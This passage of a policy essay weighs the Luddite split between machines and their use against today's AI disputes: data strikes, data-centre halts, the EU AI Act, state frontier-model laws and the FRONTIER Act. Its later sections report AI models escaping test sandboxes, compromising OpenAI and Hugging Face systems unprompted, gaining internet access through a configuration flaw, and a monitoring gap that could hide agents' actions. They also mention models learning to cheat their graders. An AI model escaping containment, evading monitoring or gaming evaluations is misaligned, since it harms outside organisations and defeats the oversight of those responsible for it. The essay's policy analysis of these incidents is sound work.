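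Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. "AI" covers a face scanner, a chatbot and a future superintelligence, and what is true of one may be false of the others. They conclude that a policy aimed at "AI" in general is bound to fail. The open letters mostly avoided this mistake by naming a threshold, but many protesters' posters did not.

The Czech philosopher Jedlička makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Some writers expect humanity to lose control gradually, as companies, governments and cultures hand one job after another to AI until people no longer matter to any of them. Jedlička objects that these writers assume nobody will fight back. He borrows an image from the military historian Alex Roland, who says an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People have a choice both when they invent something and when they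 adopt it.

This is close to the distinction between invention and adoption. Gradual loss of control and AI takeover are different fears that often go by the same name. If control slips away gradually, it does so because institutions adopt AI, and people can resist that shop by shop, as the croppers did. In the takeover that Christiano describes, AI acts before anyone has decided to adopt it. Jedlička's reply is therefore a good answer to the first fear but doesn't address the second. Even on the first, it is only moderately reassuring, because the croppers' resistance failed.

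### Work that went into the training

Many artists and writers object to AI development because companies trained their models on enormous quantities of books, pictures and web pages, mostly without asking the people who made them. This objection is about the material used for training, so it doesn't depend on how powerful the finished models are or whether anyone uses them.

For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen queer artists in the United States, including illustrators, fan-fiction writers and a maker of drone music. Eight never used generative AI and nine disliked it, but two liked it. The researchers recruited through Reddit and Twitter, so the interviews are better evidence of why such artists refuse AI than of how many do. The participants saw art as something people make for and with each other, and thought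 that both making and using generative AI went against this.

Some fan fiction writers have resisted directly by taking their stories offline, which researchers call a data strike. Others have posted sexually explicit stories to spoil AI training data, much as the weavers at Melksham cut the threads in Mr Coulthurst's looms in 1738. But a few ruined pieces of cloth cost a clothier real money, while a few stories among billions of pages probably cost an AI company nothing.

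Artists differ in what would end their objections. A novelist might be content with a licence fee, in which case her complaint is about the terms on which the model is made, not the terms on which it is used. Payment might not satisfy someone who writes fan fiction for free and gives it to friends. She wants the right to refuse, and might not mind if a company trained its model on other people's work with their consent.

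Textile machinery has little that compares with this. The closest case in the history of automation is the record-playback lathe, which recorded a machinist's movements on tape. But the machinist was present for the recording and could have stopped working.

The astronomer Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, finds a better parallel in the enclosure of English common land than in the Luddites. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners fenced off land where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood. He argues that scientific papers, Wikipedia and free software are similar commons, and that AI companies are turning them into private wealth. He cites an estimate that paying people to produce the training text would have cost more than everything else that goes into a major model, and concludes that the text supplies most of the value.

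That last inference goes too far, because the cost of replacing something doesn't measure what it contributes. The parallel also has a gap, which Williams partly concedes. A villager could not graze his cow on land that someone had fenced, but anyone can still read a paper after a company has trained on it. He replies that AI damages the commons in another way, by flooding journals and software projects with poor submissions that volunteers must sort through. But this harm comes from how AI is used, and a company that had paid for every paper it trained on would cause just as much of it.

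Williams sets aside copyright law because "that which is legal may still be unjust". The largest payment so far is the roughly $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case authors brought over books the company had copied from pirate websites. But Williams points out that AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions.

### Data centres

A data centre can train new AI models or run existing ones for customers. A local council that refuses planning permission for a data centre therefore obstructs both development and deployment, whether or not it intends to.

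Opponents have had more practical success against data centres than anywhere else in this debate. Pi and colleagues record that local activists blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. In June 2026 NPR reported that New York had moved closer to enacting a pause on new ones. By November Luccioni and LaCroix listed New York, San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton and all of Thailand as places that had temporarily halted construction. They call opposition to data centres one of the most bipartisan issues of that month's congressional elections.

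Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national pause in the United States, but Congress has not passed one. Despite its headline, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman calling for regulation. After another warning from the industry, she asked how many more engineers would have to speak up "for us to regulate this industry".

Most of the complaints Luccioni and LaCroix list concern electricity, water and land. Under the Luddites' distinction, these are objections to adopting AI in a particular place or on particular terms. A company could answer them by building its own power station, or by putting the data center in the next state, without changing the AI. But someone who fears superintelligence also has good reason to join a campaign against data centers, since training needs vast numbers of chips. So does an illustrator who has lost her clients. The Lancashire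 crowds of 1812 were similarly mixed, with colliers and a baker fighting beside the weavers.

The mixture of objections makes the campaigns strong but hard to interpret. If a utility promised that households would not pay for the new power lines, part of the coalition would presumably drop out. Local halts are also weak for the same reason as the old bans on the ribbon loom, because builders can go elsewhere. They can raise the cost of computing and slow its growth, but a halt in one state is unlikely to stop anyone from training a frontier model.

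### What voters told a pollster

Surveys seldom include separate questions about the uses of AI and its development. One exception is the poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its declaration. In it, 1,004 likely US voters answered online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The results were weighted to match the 2024 electorate, with a reported margin of error of 4.7 points.

| Statement | Agree |
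|---|---|
| Companies must clearly label AI content that people could mistake for human work | 77% |
| Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development | 77% |
| Chatbots need safety testing before release | 74% |
| Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, with strong public support | 69% |

Only 9 per cent disagreed with the statement about superintelligence. The figure for the ban is only five to eight points lower than the figures for labels and testing. The gap ought to be much larger if voters accepted AI and objected only to some of its uses.

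The poll probably overstates support for all of these measures. The institute campaigns for them, and it asked people whether they agreed with attractive statements that mentioned no costs, such as higher prices or China taking the lead in AI. People tend to agree with such statements. The similar figures might mean that voters want limits on both development and use, or only that they approve of anything that sounds careful.

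The question described a future technology and a condition for building it, so it also did not measure support for slowing AI development now. A voter could agree with the ban and still welcome a better chatbot every month, as many people who signed the statement do.

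## The line between development and use in law, 2024 to 2026

A law has to specify whom it binds and when its obligations begin, so legislators have to distinguish development from use more precisely than the voters in that poll had to. Since 2024 the European Union, three American states and several groups in the US Congress have tried to draw the line, but in different places.

### The European Union's AI Act

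Most of the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts AI by what people do with it. Article 5 bans some practices outright. For instance, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This is a refusal of adoption, like the emperor's ban on the ribbon loom, because no wage or staffing rule would make the emotion detector legal.

The Act classes other uses as "high-risk" and allows them on conditions. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses borrowers. Whoever sells such a system must manage its risks, check its training data and design it so that a person can oversee it. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. This rule sets terms of use, but it is weaker than the Politico journalists' contract, which required the company to bargain as well as give notice.

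A system's use determines whether it is high-risk, but most of the duties fall on the company that builds it and apply before it is sold. The Act's rules about use therefore also affect how companies make their products.

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI made and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Trials in real-world conditions, such as screening actual job applicants, are not exempt. On its own, Article 2 would make the Act regulate the application of AI and leave its invention almost entirely alone.

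The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models complicate the distinction between development and use. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no such rules. But the same model can write a wedding speech or screen job applicants, so the Act can't assign it to one risk category by its use. Its developer must therefore document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, in addition to the other duties.

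Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing these models, as well as the risks of selling and using them. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for this category, which can happen before training ends. A company that plans to sell its model therefore has legal duties during training.

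The Act is less clear about a model that a company keeps for itself. The preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that affect neither a service to customers nor anyone's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, describes most of the changes as adjustments to deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus created new prohibitions and gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) gives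 the dates for marking AI-generated material.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then) |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated material | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on sale by then) |
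| Two added bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and exams | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the Commission can already fine a company that ignores its duties as a developer of a general-purpose model, but the high-risk rules won't apply to employers who screen applicants with AI for another year. Legislators built the Act mainly around use, but apart from the bans, it currently regulates the makers of models more than the people who use them at work.

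### California changes its mind

California's legislature started with development rather than use. SB 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, as The Hill reported. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the clause quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

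Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether anyone had deployed a system "in high-risk environments" or used it for critical decisions. The bill would have applied the same rules to a chatbot that wrote birthday poems as to one that helped run a power station, if both used the same very expensive model.

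This is a fair criticism of a law meant to prevent harm from particular deployments. But the shutdown rule dealt with a model that its developer can't control, and where customers deploy the model has little bearing on that. Newsom's other objection, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, was about the threshold. Extending the bill to small models would have answered it but strengthened his first objection.

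A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers models based on their size, not where they are deployed. His main objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, so he probably cared more about how much a law required than about whether it regulated development or use.

SB 53 requires much less and has no shutdown requirement. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each release, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

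SB 53 goes further in one respect than the vetoed bill's critics might have expected, because it covers internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's own development, storage and use of a model. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they have assessed the risk from internal use. The law therefore covers models that no customer has used, and legislators did not have to decide whether running such a model counts as development or deployment.

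New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states' laws as enacted. The laws differ mostly in detail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both also require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Only Illinois requires independent audits.

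### The industry's case for regulating use

The best-known argument against laws like these comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. Congress put no burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but anyone who broke the law with a website was still liable. If somebody hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not "dictate how hammers are made".

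He then argues that rules on development hurt small companies most. Google can assign dozens of lawyers to a compliance form and a start-up can't, so the rules would shield large companies from competition. He also thinks such rules protect nobody, because a fraudster is guilty of fraud regardless of the mathematics behind the model he used. The money, he argues, would be better spent training prosecutors.

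Another argument, from an a16z podcast with a transcript on StationLM, is that a rule about development has to define what people are developing, and past definitions of AI now look silly. Perault makes a related complaint in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, where he asks legislators to set thresholds by a company's market presence instead of by training cost or computing power.

The point about definitions is good, and Newsom said much the same about small models. Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations will become outdated if developers learn to get more out of less computing. The point about start-ups is weaker against the laws legislators have written, because most people wouldn't call a company that spends $100 million on one training run, or earns $500 million a year, a small business. Perault is right about fraudsters, but he assumes that a person will be misusing the model.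 In that essay he doesn't address the concern of someone like Christiano, who fears a model that does harm on its own.

The firm's later proposals to Congress depart somewhat from its slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts that a government office should test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control. It also accepts that developers of powerful models should disclose basic facts, such as who built the model, when they released it, which languages it supports and what they intend it for. These disclosures would describe the product more than its safety.

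The same document proposes that Congress regulate how companies develop models and that the states police harmful uses within their borders. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* defends this division on constitutional grounds, arguing that a big state's rules on building models would in effect bind the whole country, and that regulating interstate commerce is Congress's job. Combined with the slogan, though, this division would leave development to Congress, which has not yet passed a law on it.

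### Congress tries to stop the states

The first federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI did not distinguish between development and use. In 2025 members of Congress proposed a ten-year halt to state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The halt would have covered state rules on hiring software as well as rules on training models. Supporters shortened it to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

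In an executive order that December, President Trump threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws he disliked and told the attorney general to sue them. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that a16z sent Congress its proposals the following week.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan made the distinction between development and use central to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, section 121 would override, for three years, any state law "specifically targeting the development of AI models". States could still regulate use and deployment. In return, large developers would have to publish risk frameworks and hire licensed auditors.

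This line soon proved hard to draw. According to Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would have overridden a Californian law that makes developers summarise their training data, which is plainly about development. But it would also have overridden part of another that makes companies watermark AI-generated pictures, sound and video. Viewers need watermarks once a model is in use, and the EU treats watermarking as a duty on systems companies put on the market. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a state chatbot law. If the law concerns how a company offers the chatbot to the public, it would probably not be overridden, but if obeying it means retraining the chatbot, a court could call it a law about development.

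A ban on cut-ups would have been just as hard to classify. The classification made little practical difference to the knitters, but here it would decide whether a state law survived.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan drew the line differently in their formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such duties. States would keep their rules on use, deployment, children and their own purchases of AI. This list of topics is easier for a court to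 apply than a general distinction.

The same bill would give the federal government a power over development that no state has. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its "development, deployment, or internal use". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding, and a developer who disobeyed could pay $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing at the developer's request. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors present the bill as a single national standard to replace a patchwork. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers the bill to the June draft but still objects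 to overriding the states and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senators were then negotiating a tougher draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

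The Congress elected in November wants stronger rules. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light rules. The state laws remain in force for now.

### Two meanings of "use"

The venture capitalists and the people who have reclaimed the Luddite name agree that a machine isn't to blame for what people do with it. Perault's example of the hammer is nearly the same as Marx's example of the knife. But Perault uses the premise to protect the companies that build AI, whereas Merchant and the Brookings essay use it to justify restraining the companies that deploy it.

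Perault and the Luddites' modern admirers also mean different things by "use". Perault's examples are fraud, civil rights violations and sharing intimate pictures without consent, which are illegal, or should be, and happen to be done with AI. The Luddites' modern admirers worry mostly about employers who break no law. A publisher that halves a translator's rate because she now corrects machine drafts is not making harmful use of AI in Perault's sense, and neither is a studio that pays a writer the lower rewrite fee for fixing an AI script.

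a16z's roadmap treats workers as people who need retraining and proposes nothing about pay or staffing. The firm asks Congress to modernise the apprenticeship law so that more people can get into AI jobs, whereas the knitters wanted apprenticeship rules to keep people out of theirs. The knitters' bill of 1812 was a clear case of regulating use and not development, because it regulated pay and quality without restricting any machine. Nothing in these proposals suggests that a16z would support a modern version.

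a16z would at least leave the states free to pass such laws. The June draft wouldn't have overridden Connecticut's new rule that an employer announcing a mass layoff must tell the state whether AI played a part. The draft also contained a similar rule, requiring 60 days' notice and an estimate of the share of job losses due to AI. The FRONTIER Act leaves that rule out. Someone who objects only to terms of use therefore loses very little if Congress overrides state laws on development. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on her pictures loses more, as does anyone who fears the next frontier model.

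Even people who care only about use have a reason to want some rules on development. A hospital or school that buys access to a model sees mainly its outputs, while the developer knows what went into the training and how the model did in safety tests. Critics of use-only rules argue that these rules put the legal burden on whoever is least able to foresee the harm. Comparing AI to a hammer is misleading here, because anyone who picks up a hammer knows roughly what it will do.

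The reply is strong but incomplete. A large customer can refuse to buy without a warranty, and a16z's roadmap would keep ordinary negligence lawsuits, which can be brought against developers. The customer also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether a nurse checks the answers, which was the sensible part of Newsom's complaint. But a small clinic has no power to demand a warranty, and a job applicant turned down by software has no contract with anyone. The EU addresses this by requiring developers to give information to the companies that build on their models. This duty regulates development in order to make responsible use possible. The basic facts on a16z's list would not be enough for that, because they leave out test results and known risks.

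Use-only rules are least effective when a model has no customers. When Congresswoman Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the bill, she said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch". Nobody had bought the model or misused it. If "use" begins when a product reaches the market, a use-only law would not have applied to the developer until somebody outside the company was harmed.

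## Where the comparison between textile machines and AI fails

The AI system that Houchin described had broken out of a test, which a shearing frame could not do. This and other differences between AI models and textile machines affect whether a person can object to how people use AI and still accept its development.

### One machine, thousands of jobs

A shearing frame only cut the nap of woollen cloth. When a master dresser near Huddersfield took his frames down, he gave up that use, and any cropper who walked into the workshop could see that the frames were gone.

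A general-purpose model has many uses. A publisher that already pays for one to answer letters and summarise contracts can have it translate novels as well by typing a different request. No new machine arrives, and the translator may learn of the change only when she is given a draft to correct. She could ask the publisher to cancel the subscription, but it would then also lose the help with letters and contracts, which she never objected to.

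Small master dressers had to find the money for a shearing frame, and many bought one reluctantly. A firm that already has an AI model, such as a publisher, can try it on one more task for almost nothing, so even a mediocre result may seem worth having. Use of the model in other trades also helps pay for it, but each trade has to bargain over it separately.

The wide frame, a little like AI, had more than one use, since it made pantaloons as well as cut-up stockings. The knitters tried to forbid the cut-ups and allow the pantaloons. They could check whether a hosier had obeyed by turning a stocking inside out, because a cut-up had raw edges along its seam. A page translated by AI has no comparable sign of how it was made. The EU is trying to add one by requiring AI-generated material to carry a machine-readable mark.

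Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best reply to this difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the safety of AI depends largely on the setting in which people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising something or running a fraud. They also describe a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

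On this view, people who object to a use of AI should refuse it where it happens. A hospital can reject the sepsis tool and keep the software that drafts its letters, without anyone having to refuse AI models in general.

The Luddites' distinction between machines and their use is convincing for objections about wages, surveillance and bad products, but less so for a fault in the model itself. Epic's tool failed because real wards differed from the test. But a model that has learned to cheat its graders may cheat in a similar way at every hospital and bank that uses it, because they all run the same parameters.

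The argument also offers little support to people who want AI kept out of their own trade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They criticise people who treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, which would include many signatories of the 2023 pause letter. They are nearly as critical of people who treat existing professions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

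They do accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and time was most of what the croppers could have hoped to win.

### Harm before anyone buys the machine

An inventor had to test a shearing frame before selling it, but he could use his own cloth, and a failure spoiled the cloth. An AI model can do more damage during development because of how developers train it.

The danger comes mostly in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, when the model practises on graded tasks. A model meant to work as an agent practises on a computer, where it runs commands, reads the output and tries again. Developers confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may go through it, because the scoring rewards finishing the task.

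In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the company's account. OpenAI contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company also resumed internal use of its most advanced models.

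A more serious incident, probably the one Houchin meant, had happened in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to see the full extent of the risk. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since been reviewing its models' activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

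That July incident contributed to an earlier two-week pause, which OpenAI announced in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes it as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. The other reason, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was preliminary evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule applies even to a model that the company never sells.

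Internal use carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes what happened when the company let a limited number of its own people use a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Internal use created the danger, but it also revealed failures that a developer going straight from testing to release would have discovered among its customers.

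One can reply that the distinction between a machine and its use still holds. A model in storage does nothing, and each of these incidents happened only because somebody ran one. On this reading, the developer is the model's first user, and the objection is to the terms on which OpenAI ran its models. The company answered that objection by changing the terms, much as a hosier might have gone back to the old prices.

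Building a shearing frame was always separate from working it, but reinforcement learning makes building and working an AI model the same activity, because the model has to act in order to learn. A developer who wants a model that can use a computer has to let it use computers thousands of times while it is still unfinished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the company treats the laboratory as a place where models need supervision at work.

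It is hard to judge how well the new terms will hold, because nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI safety, reported in October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

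In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

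### Models that help to build models

Shearing frames finished cloth but did not help make better frames, so a cropper could fight the mill owners who used the frames and ignore the smiths who made them. AI developers, however, now use their current models to help build the next ones.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that its model, Claude, had written more than 90 per cent of the code the company added in September 2026. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own code, which is not quite right, because a model's parameters come out of training and no one writes them line by line. But people and models do write the code that prepares the training data, runs the training and tests the result.

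The filing also reports that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls this a 45-fold rise in productivity, but more code is not always more useful work.

Anthropic has published another figure that is more relevant but less solid. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development. The estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work. The speed of the estimate's rise, from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, is more striking than either number.

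Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that laboratories may have to slow development as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). This is an objection to a use of AI, because it concerns what a company does with a model it already has, and also to development, because that use produces a stronger model. Legislators who wanted to regulate only use would have to decide whether automated research counts as use or development.

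Ordinary customers also help fund AI development. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Someone who opposes frontier training but pays for a chatbot helps fund that training. The company still made a loss, so its investors are paying as well.

This feedback has a precedent outside textiles. Engineers in the nineteenth century used lathes to make parts for other lathes, and Nasmyth's self-acting tools went into workshops that built machinery. People could still distinguish using a lathe from inventing one, because an engineer decided what to build next. If Claude only speeds up work that engineers direct, the distinction still holds.

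Kapoor and his co-authors have some evidence that AI is not much more than a tool for researchers yet. They find that AI has improved quickly at tasks where anyone can check the result, but much less at open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This matters more than how much code AI writes, because choosing a good question is the part of research that an engineer with a lathe still had to do. But the result is from this summer, and they plan to repeat the test on better models because they expect things to change.

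*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) identifies points of agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. One is that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. Although the two sides disagree about much else, they both accept a limit on one use of AI because of what that use might lead to.

### Copies that nobody can recall

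When the Luddites broke a frame, its owner had to pay a smith to mend or replace it. Textile inventions spread slowly from country to country, as machines of wood and iron. The Basel weavers who copied Hoffmann's ribbon loom, for example, had to build each loom.

An open-weight model is a file, and anyone who has downloaded it can copy it, run it on their own or rented computers without telling its developer, and train it further, for instance to stop it refusing certain requests. Burning a data centre would destroy its chips but leave every copy of the model elsewhere intact.

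A company keeps much more control over a closed model, which runs only on computers the company controls. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. Neither a government nor the company that made it could do this to an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

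Open models that are weaker than today's best closed models may match them later. A closed developer that refuses to allow a dangerous use may therefore only delay it until open models catch up.

OpenAI's policy paper on cybersecurity calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which people can find and repair vulnerable software before the ability to attack it becomes widely available. OpenAI sells closed models and would gain from rules that burdened open ones, but Kapoor and his co-authors, who don't sell models, also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

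Copying makes much less difference to a dispute between workers and an employer. Under the Hollywood writers' contract, a studio owes the full fee for rewriting an AI draft whichever model produced it. San Francisco's ban on face searches by its police also still applies if the police download a model. Copying weakens control over who has a model, but neither the Writers Guild nor San Francisco relied on that control. Kapoor and his co-authors conclude that society should rely less on restricting who has AI models and more on becoming hard to damage.

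Open-weight models let workers own the machine, which many knitters did not. The men who worked for J. and George Ray in 1814 could strike because most of them owned their frames. A cooperative of translators could run an open-weight model today without paying rent. But the Rays could not copy their workmen's frames overnight, whereas a publisher can download the same model as the cooperative. Owning the model might therefore give the translators an income, but it would not give them the power to stop anyone else's work.

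### People with nobody to bargain with

A knitter in 1811 knew which hosier had cut his rate and by how much. He could therefore name the remedy, and he knew where to find the hosier. Film writers and journalists have won wage demands of the same kind from their employers.

People who fear the most advanced AI have no equivalent of the hosier. The loss they fear hasn't happened, and even Christiano's figures for its likelihood are guesses. Nearly everyone it would affect neither works for nor buys from the companies involved, and most live in countries with no frontier developer. The organisations that OpenAI contacted about its agents' activity had taken no part in the experiments, and they learned of the activity afterwards from OpenAI.

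Even investors would find it hard to get a say in how AI companies are run. Rijo reports that seven founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic once its shares are trading. The people whose writing was used to train the models are in an even weaker position because, as Williams points out, there is no practical way to ask them all for consent.

The companies' own researchers come closest to having a say. More than a thousand of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", and no laboratory could train its next model if they all stopped work. But this power may not last, just as the cotton spinners lost theirs to the self-acting mule. If models already write nine tenths of a laboratory's code, its staff have less work to withhold each year. Researchers who think they might one day need to refuse work have some reason to settle the terms early.

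Adults in a democracy do have a say over AI, because they can elect people who will bind developers by law, as voters in several American states already have. Few framework knitters could vote, and the peers who rejected their bill in one afternoon had nothing to fear from them. The Luddites' own bargaining also left people out. The women whose frames they broke had no say in the declaration from Sherwood Forest, and neither did the customers who liked cheap stockings. People were excluded from such decisions long before AI, though AI has made the problem larger.

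That reply meets much of the difficulty but leaves two gaps. First, a legislature can bind only the developers within its reach, so citizens of Kenya or Peru cannot rely on their own legislatures to control developers abroad. Second, bargaining depends on being able to try again. The knitters accepted promises in December 1811, but many hosiers ignored those promises, and the knitters went back to breaking frames. A union that gets a bad clause can seek a better one in the next contract. A permanent loss of control over AI would allow no second round, which is why so many people who fear it want conditions in place before anyone builds AI that could cause it.

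### Where the comparison holds

The textile comparison is still a good one for most people whose work AI is changing now, for example on the question of who owns the tools. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent every week, even when the hosier gave them no work. A freelance illustrator who depends on a closed model also pays her subscription in slack months, and the company can raise the price or withdraw the model. Withdrawal can happen fast, as it did when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

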